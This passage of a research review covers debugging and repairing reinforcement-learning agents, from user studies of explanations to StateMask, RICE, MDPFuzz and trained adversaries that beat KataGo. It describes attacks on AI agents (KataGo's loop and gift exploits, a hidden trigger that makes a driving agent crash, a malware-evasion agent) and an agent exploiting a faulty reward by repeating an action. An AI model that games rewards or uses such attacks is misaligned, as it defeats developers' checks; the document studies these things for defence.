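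The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side. Participants believed the agents were human players. They then said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

No kind of summary worked for every agent. People who saw only an agent's worst moments underestimated the good player and thought all three agents had similar problems, while people who saw only the best moments missed weaknesses. A mix of common and rare situations gave a fairly accurate picture overall. A video combining every kind of clip did badly and left people the least confident, possibly because the clips were too varied to make sense of.

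People thought the agent that feared water needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was jumping onto the logs. The scoring was also flawed for this agent, because it measured whether people could tell where the agent died rather than why it failed. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers about practice with where each agent died, but this agent never died in the river because it never jumped in. Someone who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would have lost marks.

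### Searching for a planted fault

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a fault that was hard to spot from its score or its play. In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at aliens. The researchers hid the agent's own ship from it, then trained it until it scored about as well as a normal agent. They had first tried more obvious faults, but people could see them. For example, an agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half.

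Their explanation is an altered game screen that answers the question "what would have to be different for the agent to do something else?" A neural network compresses the agent's internal activity into a point z, then looks for a nearby point z′ where a different action, a′, is more likely:

minimise ‖z′ − z‖² + log(1 − π(z′, a′))

Here π(z′, a′) is the probability of the new action. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. Another network then draws a matching screen. For the faulty agent, the ship didn't move in any of these pictures, which strongly suggested that the agent was ignoring the ship's position.

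The study had 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which agent was faulty and which of four kinds of object it couldn't see. Half of them then studied 20 generated explanations, ten for each agent. The other half studied real game screens instead. These were the closest screens, out of 25 million recorded, on which the agent took a different action. For every explanation, participants marked the objects the agent seemed to focus on. They then saw a tally of their own marks and answered the original questions again.

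Among the 30 people shown generated screens, the share who identified the faulty agent rose from 57 to 90 percent (17 to 27 people). None of them could name the fault beforehand, and 60 percent could afterwards. In the group shown real screens, the share who identified the faulty agent fell from 63 to 47 percent, which could be due to chance. This group had the same practice, questions and tally as the first but didn't improve, so the first group's gain probably came from the generated screens. The real screens were often too different from the original to help, with many aliens added or removed.

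The result is less convincing as a test of debugging because the researchers used a different setting for the faulty agent's pictures to make the changes easier to see. A developer who didn't know which agent was faulty couldn't have done this. However, Huber and colleagues later found a similar clue with their own method. Their screens sometimes changed the normal agent's ship but never the faulty agent's, and the same was true of screens made with Olson and colleagues' method.

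*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) lets people search recordings of an agent driving on a simulated motorway for the clips they want. A person can use drop-down menus to ask, for example, for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and is behind some other car throughout. ASQ-IT translates the request into a formula of temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events, and finds the clips that match. In a usability test, 40 people without training in logic learned to use it, and about 90 percent answered correctly on four of the six questions.

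For the debugging study, the researchers joined two agents. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane next to another car, and then the second took over. In one case, the second agent tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to find the triggers, eight of them with ASQ-IT and five with 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

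In the crash task, participants watched two videos of the fault, proposed a trigger for it, and then used their tool to check their idea. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea, and four of those six got closer to the right answer. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user revised hers, and she did worse. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave up a correct idea for a vaguer one because they couldn't retrieve the clips that would have confirmed it.

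These groups are far too small for a reliable comparison of success rates. The fault also suited ASQ-IT, since it had a definite trigger that the menus could describe. Like a concept bottleneck, the tool is limited to what an expert lists in advance, so people can't search for a trigger that isn't on the menus. But the study does show why a search tool might help, since people could use it to test their ideas instead of waiting for the right clip to appear in a fixed set.

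The procedure people follow may matter as much as the tool. After-action review is a military routine for working out what happened on a mission and why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested a version for AI with people who knew the agent's domain. Oregon State University, whose researchers took part in the project, reports that participants found far more bugs with the review, and more consistently. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labeling the bugs may have helped by encouraging participants to look beyond single instances.

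The Space Invaders study used some of the same discipline by requiring participants to record what they noticed 20 times and then look at the totals. Both groups found the chart of these totals helpful, but the group with real screens shows that such a routine isn't enough when the explanations are poor.

### Repairing a Super Mario player

After someone finds a fault in a policy, most of the work of repairing it remains. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, had people find and repair faults in an agent that played a clone of Super Mario Bros. The researchers trained the agent on the game's first level, then designed a new level with three places where it would fail. In one, it ran straight into an enemy when there were coins overhead. In another, it jumped at an enemy, hit a platform above and died. In the third, it jumped in circles forever in front of a trapped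 enemy.

Users could pause the game and ask why the agent had or hadn't chosen an action. The answer listed the features of the scene that seemed to matter, the agent's estimate of how safe the action was, and the agent's current goal. To find that goal, the system simulated the next two seconds and picked the part of the reward that grew most, which is a simple reward decomposition. For the first fault, the answer was that running right was certainly safe, which pointed to a mistake in the agent's estimate of what would happen next.

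Users repaired the agent by editing the explanation. They could choose which features mattered, suggest a better action and set a new goal, such as killing the enemy. The system then built a small practice area from that situation. The agent tried the suggested action first and explored from there, with the new goal as its only reward. After the agent succeeded three times, the system calculated a new policy and copied it into every state that matched the chosen features. This took 5 to 30 seconds.

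The 13 participants were not experts in reinforcement learning, though eight had a background in computer science. Twelve of them got the agent through the level, and fixing the three faults took 25 minutes on average. For comparison, the researchers trained eight new agents with altered rewards, which took three to seven hours each. Two of these fixed none of the faults, and the other six fixed all but the first.

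This is strong evidence that people without specialist training can repair an agent when they have the right controls, but weaker evidence that the explanations helped, because nobody used the editing tools without the explanations. Participants could also test each change and try again, as in Trivedi and colleagues' study of readable programs. They might have succeeded just by showing the agent what to do.

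The repairs also needed testing on other levels, because each one affected every state that shared the chosen features. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that repairs with conflicting goals can cause new unwanted behaviour.

### Less effort or a better diagnosis?

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of people's decisions separately from the effort involved. The robot arms in the study learned by copying human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but developers face the same problem of using recordings of a policy's attempts to work out why it fails.

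A behaviour graph condenses many recordings into one diagram. The method cuts each attempt into short stretches and groups those that look similar to the robot's own network. Each group becomes a node, such as reaching for a bowl, and a model that can interpret images writes a caption for it. Arrows show how often one behaviour leads to another, or to success or failure. Each node also has a success rate:

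success rate of a behaviour = successful attempts that included it ÷ all attempts that included it

If 20 attempts included a certain grasp and five of them succeeded, the grasp would have a success rate of 25 percent. A developer can click on the grasp in the graph to watch those attempts. A failure may have an earlier cause, such as a badly placed object that makes the grasp difficult, so the graph also shows the whole path to the failure.

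In the study, 18 people looked at 60 attempts at each of three tasks and decided which new demonstrations would improve the robot most. They used the graph for one of the first two tasks and ordinary videos for the other. For the third, they could choose between the two, and 16 picked the graph. On average, participants rated effort 37.6 percent lower and time pressure 40.3 percent lower with the graph than with videos.

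The researchers had already collected 30 extra demonstrations for every option and retrained the robot on each set. They could therefore score each decision by its regret, here the gap in success rate between the best retrained policy and the one the participant chose. This measures diagnosis well because it depends on whether the repair works. Regret was 0.9 percentage points higher with the graph, with a plausible range from 6.1 points lower to 8.5 points higher, and confidence hardly differed either.

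The graph was therefore more convenient, but the study provides no evidence that it led to better decisions. Bauer and colleagues go further and conclude that the graph loses a negligible amount of information compared with videos, but the range is too wide to support that because it includes a loss of several points. Good decisions also couldn't be distinguished from bad ones in one of the three tasks, cooking, because none of the options made a significant difference to the robot's success rate at putting vegetables in a pot and closing the lid.

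Convenience could matter more with more data. A person can watch 60 attempts but not every recording from a large fleet of robots, and at that scale a graph might reveal faults that people would otherwise never see. Testing this would require far more recordings and a fault rare enough that someone watching only a sample would miss it.

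## Retraining from the moments an explanation marks as critical

In the Super Mario study, people chose the situations where the agent needed practice, but software can also choose them. Some methods rank the moments of an episode by how much they affect the return, then restart training from the most critical ones. Others search for starting situations where the policy fails, so developers can retrain it on them.

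### Finding the moments that matter

Many of a policy's individual decisions hardly affect the outcome. Pang, Yuan and Wang (*MDPFuzz*, 2021) forced a trained driving policy to steer as far left or right as possible in randomly chosen frames of a ten-second drive. None of 1,000 drives ended in a collision when they did this in 1 percent of the frames, and only 11.5 percent did when they did it in half of them.

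StateMask finds the exceptions. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. The agent's own weights stay fixed. The mask tries to keep the return the same:

minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

Here η is the expected return. The mask could do this perfectly by never randomising an action, so it must also randomise a minimum share of them. After training, the critical states are those where the mask does not randomise the agent's action.

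In Pong, an agent can safely move at random for a while after hitting the ball away, but a random move as the ball arrives may lose the point. StateMask therefore marks as critical the frames in which the ball approaches the agent's paddle. An agent that relied on its opponent's paddle to choose its moves would probably have the same critical frames, so the marked frames show when the agent's choices matter but not what they depend on.

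Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, StateMask doesn't depend on the agent's own estimates, because it measures the effect on the actual return. To test a ranking, the researchers replay an episode up to its most critical stretch, force random actions there, and let the agent finish. They score the result as follows:

fidelity score = log(d ÷ d_max) − log(l ÷ L)

d is the average change in return, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the episode. If randomising 10 percent of an episode causes half of the largest possible change, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. StateMask scored higher than three earlier methods in all ten games, though the test suits StateMask because it learned by randomising actions.

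StateMask's ranking of steps was much more useful for attacking agents than for improving them. Attacks on 10 percent of the steps, chosen with StateMask, cut a Pong agent's win rate by 84.9 percentage points. Retraining the agent from its critical moments raised the win rate by only 1.87 points, and the largest gain across the four games in the main results was 2.42 points. A moment can be critical even if the agent already handles it well, in which case more practice there won't help much.

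### Fault localisation without lines of code

Software testers rank the parts of a program in a similar way, using spectrum-based fault localisation. They run the program on many tests and record which lines each test executes. They rank lines as most suspicious if they run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones.

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) apply this to policies by treating states like lines of code. They run the policy many times, replacing its action in randomly chosen states with a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. A run succeeds if its return exceeds a threshold. A state is important if following the policy there is correlated with success.

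They combine four formulas from software testing. One of them, Tarantula, gives the following score when success takes the place of failure:

importance = s ÷ (s + f)

Here s is the share of successful runs through a state that followed the policy there, and f is the same share for failed runs. Suppose 50 successful and 50 failed runs pass through the start of the treasure grid, with random moves as the default. If 45 of the successful runs and 15 of the failed runs followed the policy there, the score is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. On an open square where a random move does little harm, s and f are nearly equal, so the score is about 0.5.

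To check the ranking, the researchers built pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. In cart-pole, a pruned policy needed to follow the original policy in 31 percent of states to recover 90 percent of the original return, compared with 65 percent of states under a random ranking. In Pong, it needed 21 percent of states, compared with 79 percent under a random ranking.

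The share of states a pruned policy needs can make a policy look simpler than it is, because some states come up far more often than others. In the Atari game StarGunner, the pruned policy needed 40 percent of the states, but these accounted for 99 percent of its steps. In six other Atari games, no pruned policy recovered 90 percent of the return. A follow-up, *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023), ranks groups of related states instead and argues that this describes their importance more accurately.

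Pouget and colleagues also compared a good cart-pole policy with a poor one. In the top-ranked tenth of states, the two policies chose the same action 80 percent of the time. They differed mostly in lower-ranked states, so a developer who looked only at the top would have missed most of the poor policy's faults.

### How RICE retrains a policy

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, use critical states to retrain a policy that has stopped improving. Their method works as follows:

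1. Train a mask network for the existing policy.
2. Before each new attempt, choose where to start. With probability p, run the existing policy, find the most critical state of that episode and reset the simulator to it. Otherwise, use a normal start.
3. Add a reward for reaching unfamiliar states during the attempt.
4. Update the policy with PPO, and repeat from step 2.

The mask in RICE is a simplified version of StateMask. It maximises the masked agent's return plus a small bonus for every action it randomises. This assumes that random actions are never better on average than the policy's own, which can be false when the policy makes a serious mistake. On the treasure grid, the short-sighted agent steps west and gets 1 point. If a random action sends it east instead, it loses 5 points in the pit, but from there even this agent prefers the large treasure, and it finishes with 5 points.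 The simplified mask would therefore learn to randomise the first move, and the agent's worst mistake would rank as unimportant.

The StateMask researchers had tried a mask that maximised the return, and found it less faithful than their own on poorly trained policies. In the RICE experiments, the two kinds of mask had similar fidelity scores, and the simplified one, which maximised the return, took 16.8 percent less time to train.

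The second step produces a mixed starting distribution:

μ(s) = βd(s) + (1 − β)ρ(s)

Here ρ is the distribution of normal starts, d is the distribution of critical states, and β is the share of attempts that begin at a critical state. Suppose a driving agent normally starts at the edge of town. In 60 percent of its drives the most critical moment is a lane change, and in the other 40 percent it is a junction. With β at 0.25, the starts are:

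| Starting point | Calculation | Share of attempts | Attempts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of town | 0.75 × 1 | 75% | 750 |
| Lane change | 0.25 × 0.6 | 15% | 150 |
| Junction | 0.25 × 0.4 | 10% | 100 |

If β were 1, the agent would practise the lane change 600 times and the junction 400 times, but it would never practise driving to either of them.

For the exploration reward, RICE uses two networks. One, f, has fixed random weights, and the other, f̂, learns to predict its output. The total reward for a move to state s′ is:

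R + λ|f(s′) − f̂(s′)|²

R is the ordinary reward and λ scales the bonus. The prediction is poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is large there and shrinks as the agent visits them more often.

The researchers tested each component on an agent that modifies malicious software to get it past a detector, a task used to find weaknesses in detectors. The original agent succeeded 33.8 percent of the time, which rose to 38.8 percent after more ordinary training. An agent retrained only from critical states succeeded 50.8 percent of the time from those states but 36.2 percent from normal starts, because it had overfitted to the later part of the task. Mixing in normal starts raised this to 58.4 percent, and adding the exploration reward raised it to 68.2 percent.

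### What the explanation contributes

RICE could improve a policy just because it adds training, widens the range of starting states and rewards exploration. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers also ran RICE with restart states picked at random from those the policy had visited. The table shows the average final reward for three simulated walking or running robots and a driving task.

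| Task | Before | More ordinary training | RICE, random restarts | RICE, critical restarts | Share of the gain achieved with random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 | 21% |

For the robots, the explanation added very little. Random restarts and additional ordinary training each achieved most of the improvement. In Hopper, the 15-point difference between random and critical restarts is smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

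In the driving task, critical restarts raised the reward by 6.73, while random restarts raised it by only 1.42, less than ordinary training did. The choice of restart point probably matters more in driving because a drive can depend on a single decision, whereas a running robot repeats much the same movement, so one restart is about as good as another. In one example, the agent crashed after crossing two lanes into the path of another car. The mask marked the lane change rather than the collision, and the retrained agent took a different route. However, restarting only from critical states, as the older StateMask procedure does, reduced the driving reward to 7.62.

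The explanation also helped in a network-defence task, where scores are negative and higher is better. Restarting from the moments it marked as critical raised the score from −23.64 to −20.02, while restarting from random moments lowered it to −25.94.

These results show higher returns on the tasks the agents had trained on, but they don't establish that the agents would perform better on different roads or with a robot of a different weight.

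RICE also assumes that developers can reset the simulator to any state the agent has visited. Many simulators allow this, but a real car can't return to the moment before a lane change with the surrounding traffic in the same place. Cheng and colleagues suggest training an agent to reach the critical state through a series of intermediate goals, which would avoid the reset but give the agent another task to learn.

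This kind of retraining also requires the original policy to have visited most of the states that a good policy would need. In a version of Mountain Car, the agent had barely moved from its starting point, so the mask had no useful states to choose from and RICE only rewarded exploration.

### When the explanation exposed a faulty reward

The highest success rate in the malware task came from researchers investigating an odd explanation. The agent often compressed the same file several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but the mask marked only the first compression as important, so the researchers checked how the program calculated the reward.

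The researchers found that the reward function compared the detector's latest score with its initial score instead of the score one step earlier. An agent could therefore repeat an action that no longer had any effect and keep earning the reward from the first time it worked. The researchers corrected the comparison and tripled the intermediate rewards, which had been close to zero. A newly trained agent succeeded 72.0 percent of the time, up from 42.2 percent with the old reward. With the old reward, RICE had raised the success rate from 42.2 percent to 57.5 percent, and had reached 68.2 percent in the test of its components.

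We don't know how much each of the two changes contributed, but the case includes every step of debugging, from an unexpected observation to a tested repair. Restarting from critical states could not have corrected the reward, because the agent would still have been learning from incorrect reward values.

Later work has mostly changed how the explanation is produced. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids training a mask by having a language model read records of past episodes, pick the critical states and give a reason for each. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the mask to groups of agents, and lists heavy computation and limited exploration among StateMask's weaknesses. *UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) goes beyond ranking moments by trying to explain why the agent falls short of the best possible policy.

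*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the warning about overfitting, but it cites the RICE experiments as its evidence, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) still describes using explanations to guide training as under-explored.

### Searching for situations that cause failures

Critical states come from episodes the policy has already played, so the method can't find failures that didn't occur in those episodes. Fuzz testing looks for new failures by making many small changes to a program's input. MDPFuzz applies this to policies. It changes the starting situation, such as the positions of cars, then lets the policy act without interference. A crash counts as a fault only if better actions could have avoided it.

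MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting situations and prefers to alter those where a small change has a large effect:

sensitivity = |r − r′| ÷ ‖Δs‖

Here r and r′ are the returns before and after a small random change Δs. If the altered start causes a crash, MDPFuzz records it. Otherwise, it adds the start to the pool if the return fell or if the policy went through an unfamiliar sequence of states. This second criterion, called coverage guidance, is meant to keep the search from revisiting the same kind of situation.

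Pang and colleagues ran the search for 12 hours on each of five systems, three times over. The table shows the averages.

| System | Altered starts tested | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| Driving, learned by imitation | 3,167 | 88 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 531,200 | 81 |
| Two-legged walker | 6,602 | 124 |

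The crash counts don't show which systems are safer, because the tasks differ and some simulators run much faster than others. Two hours of random sampling, done before the search, produced only one crash for the first driving policy.

To repair the aircraft system, the researchers then labelled the frames leading to crashes with the actions that would have avoided them, added ordinary flights and continued training the networks. A new 12-hour search found 29 crashes, down from 139. On 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary starts, the average reward was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after.

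This is good evidence that the repair covered more than the crashes in the training data, because the second search generated new situations. Ordinary performance also held up on average, though the average could hide new mistakes in a few situations. However, the aircraft networks had learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning. Pang and colleagues say other models could be repaired the same way, but they did not try it on the driving policy, which takes 57 days to train.

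### What the replication found

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. For example, in the task with three agents, the pool stored each run's final situations instead of its starting ones. They corrected and reran the code, then wrote a new version from the published description and tested it on the four original tasks and three new ones.

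The new version confirmed that fuzzing finds failures. With 5,000 tests per method, fuzzing beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. In Lunar Lander, the policy failed from only about 0.5 percent of starts, and all the methods did equally well, although the researchers had expected fuzzing to have an advantage because the failures were concentrated in certain regions.

The replication contradicted the claim that coverage guidance helps. A simpler fuzzer without it found at least as many failures in every task, with 33 percent more in driving and 175 percent more in aircraft collision avoidance. In most tasks, calculating coverage also took longer than running the tests. Twenty other combinations of settings didn't change the conclusion. The study did not repeat the repair, so it isn't evidence for or against the fall from 139 crashes to 29.

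*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides a common tool for running such searches. Three of its four authors also worked on the replication. They used the tool to test a Lunar Lander policy with random testing, fuzzing and an evolutionary search, which builds new tests from those with the lowest rewards. Fuzzing and the evolutionary search found separate clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the initial push sent the spacecraft down and to the right. A developer who used only one method could therefore be misled about where the policy fails.

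In cart-pole, Gross and colleagues found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from a difficult start but failed from an easier one, where the pole leaned less. They suggest that retraining could make the policy more robust, but treat this as outside the scope of their work. Retraining would also be harder than the aircraft repair if nobody could label the right actions, because the agent would have to practise from the failed starts and discover better actions itself. To tell whether the retraining had worked, a developer would then need to search again for failures and test the policy on ordinary starts.

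## KataGo: retraining a Go program against known attacks

In a two-player game, developers can look for a policy's failures by training an opponent to cause them. Such an opponent, called an adversarial policy, learns to beat a particular agent, whether or not it becomes good at the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained one against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players.

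The same adversary loses to amateurs. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, on a public Go server, and a team member who was new to the game beat it by 36.5 points and then by 65.5. Its wins over KataGo therefore can't be explained by greater overall skill at Go, so it must be exploiting a specific fault.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of its chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses both to search possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

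Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but not read its weights. The adversary started with random weights and first faced early versions of KataGo, then later versions, and finally later versions with more search.

The researchers' first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind, and won 99.9 percent of games against a version that did no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched program. But when they trained a new adversary against that program, it found a different and much more serious weakness.

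### A loop of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. A large group is usually safe if it has plenty of liberties or can capture some of the stones around it.

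The second adversary starts by placing a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a closed loop, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the loop, often by capturing the small group inside it, and even someone who had played for a few months might find the right move. But KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and loses too many stones to recover.

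For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A tool such as HIGHLIGHTS, which selects important moments using the agent's own estimates, could therefore miss the mistake that loses the game.

More search helps, but not enough. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

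| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each the last point at which it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

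### What causes the mistake?

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly when a group forms a loop. If the network passes information from stone to stone along a loop with eight liberties, it may count the same eight again on each trip round, because it has no way to detect that it has already counted them. The group would then seem very hard to capture. Loops are rare in normal games, so self-play would seldom have corrected this.

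Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the mistake inside the network. They compared its activations on pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, enough to break the loop but not to change who was winning. A few channels in layer 26 differed across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo trained on attack positions, which is further evidence that they are involved. But other differences appeared in earlier layers, so these channels may not be the root cause. The researchers suggest the channels as a possible target for repair but did not test a repair.

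People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the public server without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo lost one of the first two games of a July 2026 match against KataGo despite receiving two extra stones in each, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

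Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the adversary's search still assumed it was playing KataGo. People have used the attack successfully against both programs, as well as against FineArt and Sai.

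### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, Wu began adding positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. About 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the updated program, and the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary still captured a loop, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

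*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this contest and tested two other defences. The table compares attacks that already existed when each defence was complete with attacks trained against the finished program. The figures in brackets are the defended program's visits per move.

| Defended program | Existing attack wins | New attack wins |
|---|---|---|
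| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (1,600) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) |
| Go program with a different type of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Between the first two rows, the researchers found two attacks on the December 2023 version. One used another loop and won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The other, the "gift attack", won 91 percent at 512 visits without using a loop. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from FAR.AI, explains that in the gift attack KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently to capture one back. But the rules forbid recapturing because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group that KataGo had effectively defeated survives. The mistake is strange because the network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

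Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the loop attack's win rate fell to 3 percent and the gift attack won none of 200 games. The researchers then trained another adversary, which made a larger, oblong loop. This adversary won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

Retraining made the attacks harder for people to copy, but not consistently. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the earlier loop attack on the December 2023 version at 512 visits. The larger loop attack worked on the third attempt, even though the same version was using 4,096 visits.

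### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Training against a larger variety of attacks might have taught KataGo a general defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore started with the 2022 version and alternated between training it to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved program. In each defence round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary play. It still became slightly weaker, losing 66 percent of its games against the version it had started from.

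After nine rounds, the program beat all the adversaries it had trained against in the great majority of games, given a reasonable amount of search. The researchers then trained the adversary once more, and it won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The adversary made a loop around a small diamond of stones.

Every adversary in the series used a loop, but the loops differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to beat one variation would almost certainly beat the others, but the defences the network had learned did not carry over from one variation to the next.

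More rounds might help, but over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took about 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster attack methods so that the program can train against many more variations.

### Replacing the network

The Go programs known to share the weakness probably all use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large loops. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program learned only from games against itself. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

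The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against this program without having trained against it. After further training, it won 78 percent, even though the program was now using 65,536 visits. The program also made the mistake on a small 11-by-11 board. In one position that Black should win, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent. When the researchers changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right.

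This is good evidence that convolution isn't necessary for the fault, though a deeper transformer or another design might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to learn about loops. *Beyond the Board* also suggests that something about Go itself could be responsible. Nobody has yet trained an equally strong program in a different way to distinguish between these explanations.

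### Why a fresh attacker is a stricter test

New games against an old adversary test whether a repair works on positions that the program hasn't seen. But the adversary keeps using much the same strategy, so the program can pass by learning to counter only that strategy. A new attacker trained against the repaired program can change its strategy until it finds one that still works. Testing with a new attacker is stricter than testing on new levels from the same generator, as in CoinRun, because the attacker searches for situations that the retraining didn't cover.

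The result also depends on how much effort the attacker makes. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a policy's robustness by the least computing needed to train an opponent that beats it at a chosen rate:

C(π, q) = min compute(A), over all opponents A that beat π in at least a share q of games

Here π is the policy under attack, and A may use no more computing per move than π. The attacker that won 75 percent of games against the May 2024 version took about 9 percent as much training as KataGo, including the earlier adversaries it was built from. At 4,096 visits, C(π, 0.75) is therefore at most about 9 percent of KataGo's training. The true figure could be much lower, since nobody can try every way of training an attacker.

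For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the program that had been through nine rounds, without using the intermediate versions. These adversaries won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. If the researchers had tried only these two, the program would have looked fairly robust with more search, but the adversary from the main series showed that it wasn't.

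*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a later study of other agents, compared hundreds of training settings for attackers and found that the strongest settings against one defence were rarely the strongest against another. A developer who tests a new version with the settings that broke the old one could therefore overestimate the new version's robustness.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on training compute. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where an ordinary skilled person could take over and consistently get a much better result. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses when the person takes over, but the person gets no hindsight. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur could save the loop or decline to offer the gift. The standard is useful for debugging because it separates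 faults that people can recognise from the small errors that any player makes in a game too complex to play perfectly.

### Has any defence held since?

No Go program appears to have withstood a newly trained attacker in any test published by December 2026. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger KataGo networks released from May 2024 onward, which may be more robust. They cite one promising result from other researchers, whose network combining convolution with a transformer handled a set of loop positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

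Informal reports suggest that the problem persists. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie claimed that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, seemingly foolish moves, even when the program starts with a nine-stone handicap in its favor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his claim in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The method sounds much like the loop attack, but the claim is anecdotal and doesn't establish which versions are vulnerable.

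Similar failures have appeared in other games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested defences, including adversarial retraining, in settings such as the strategy game StarCraft II. It reports that robustness collapsed when the attackers retrained and their density changed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents that had learned poker and other games through self-play, using an adversary that removed some of their available actions. Longer training did not restore their performance. A Go opponent has no such power, so the result is weaker evidence about whether ordinary opponents could exploit these agents.

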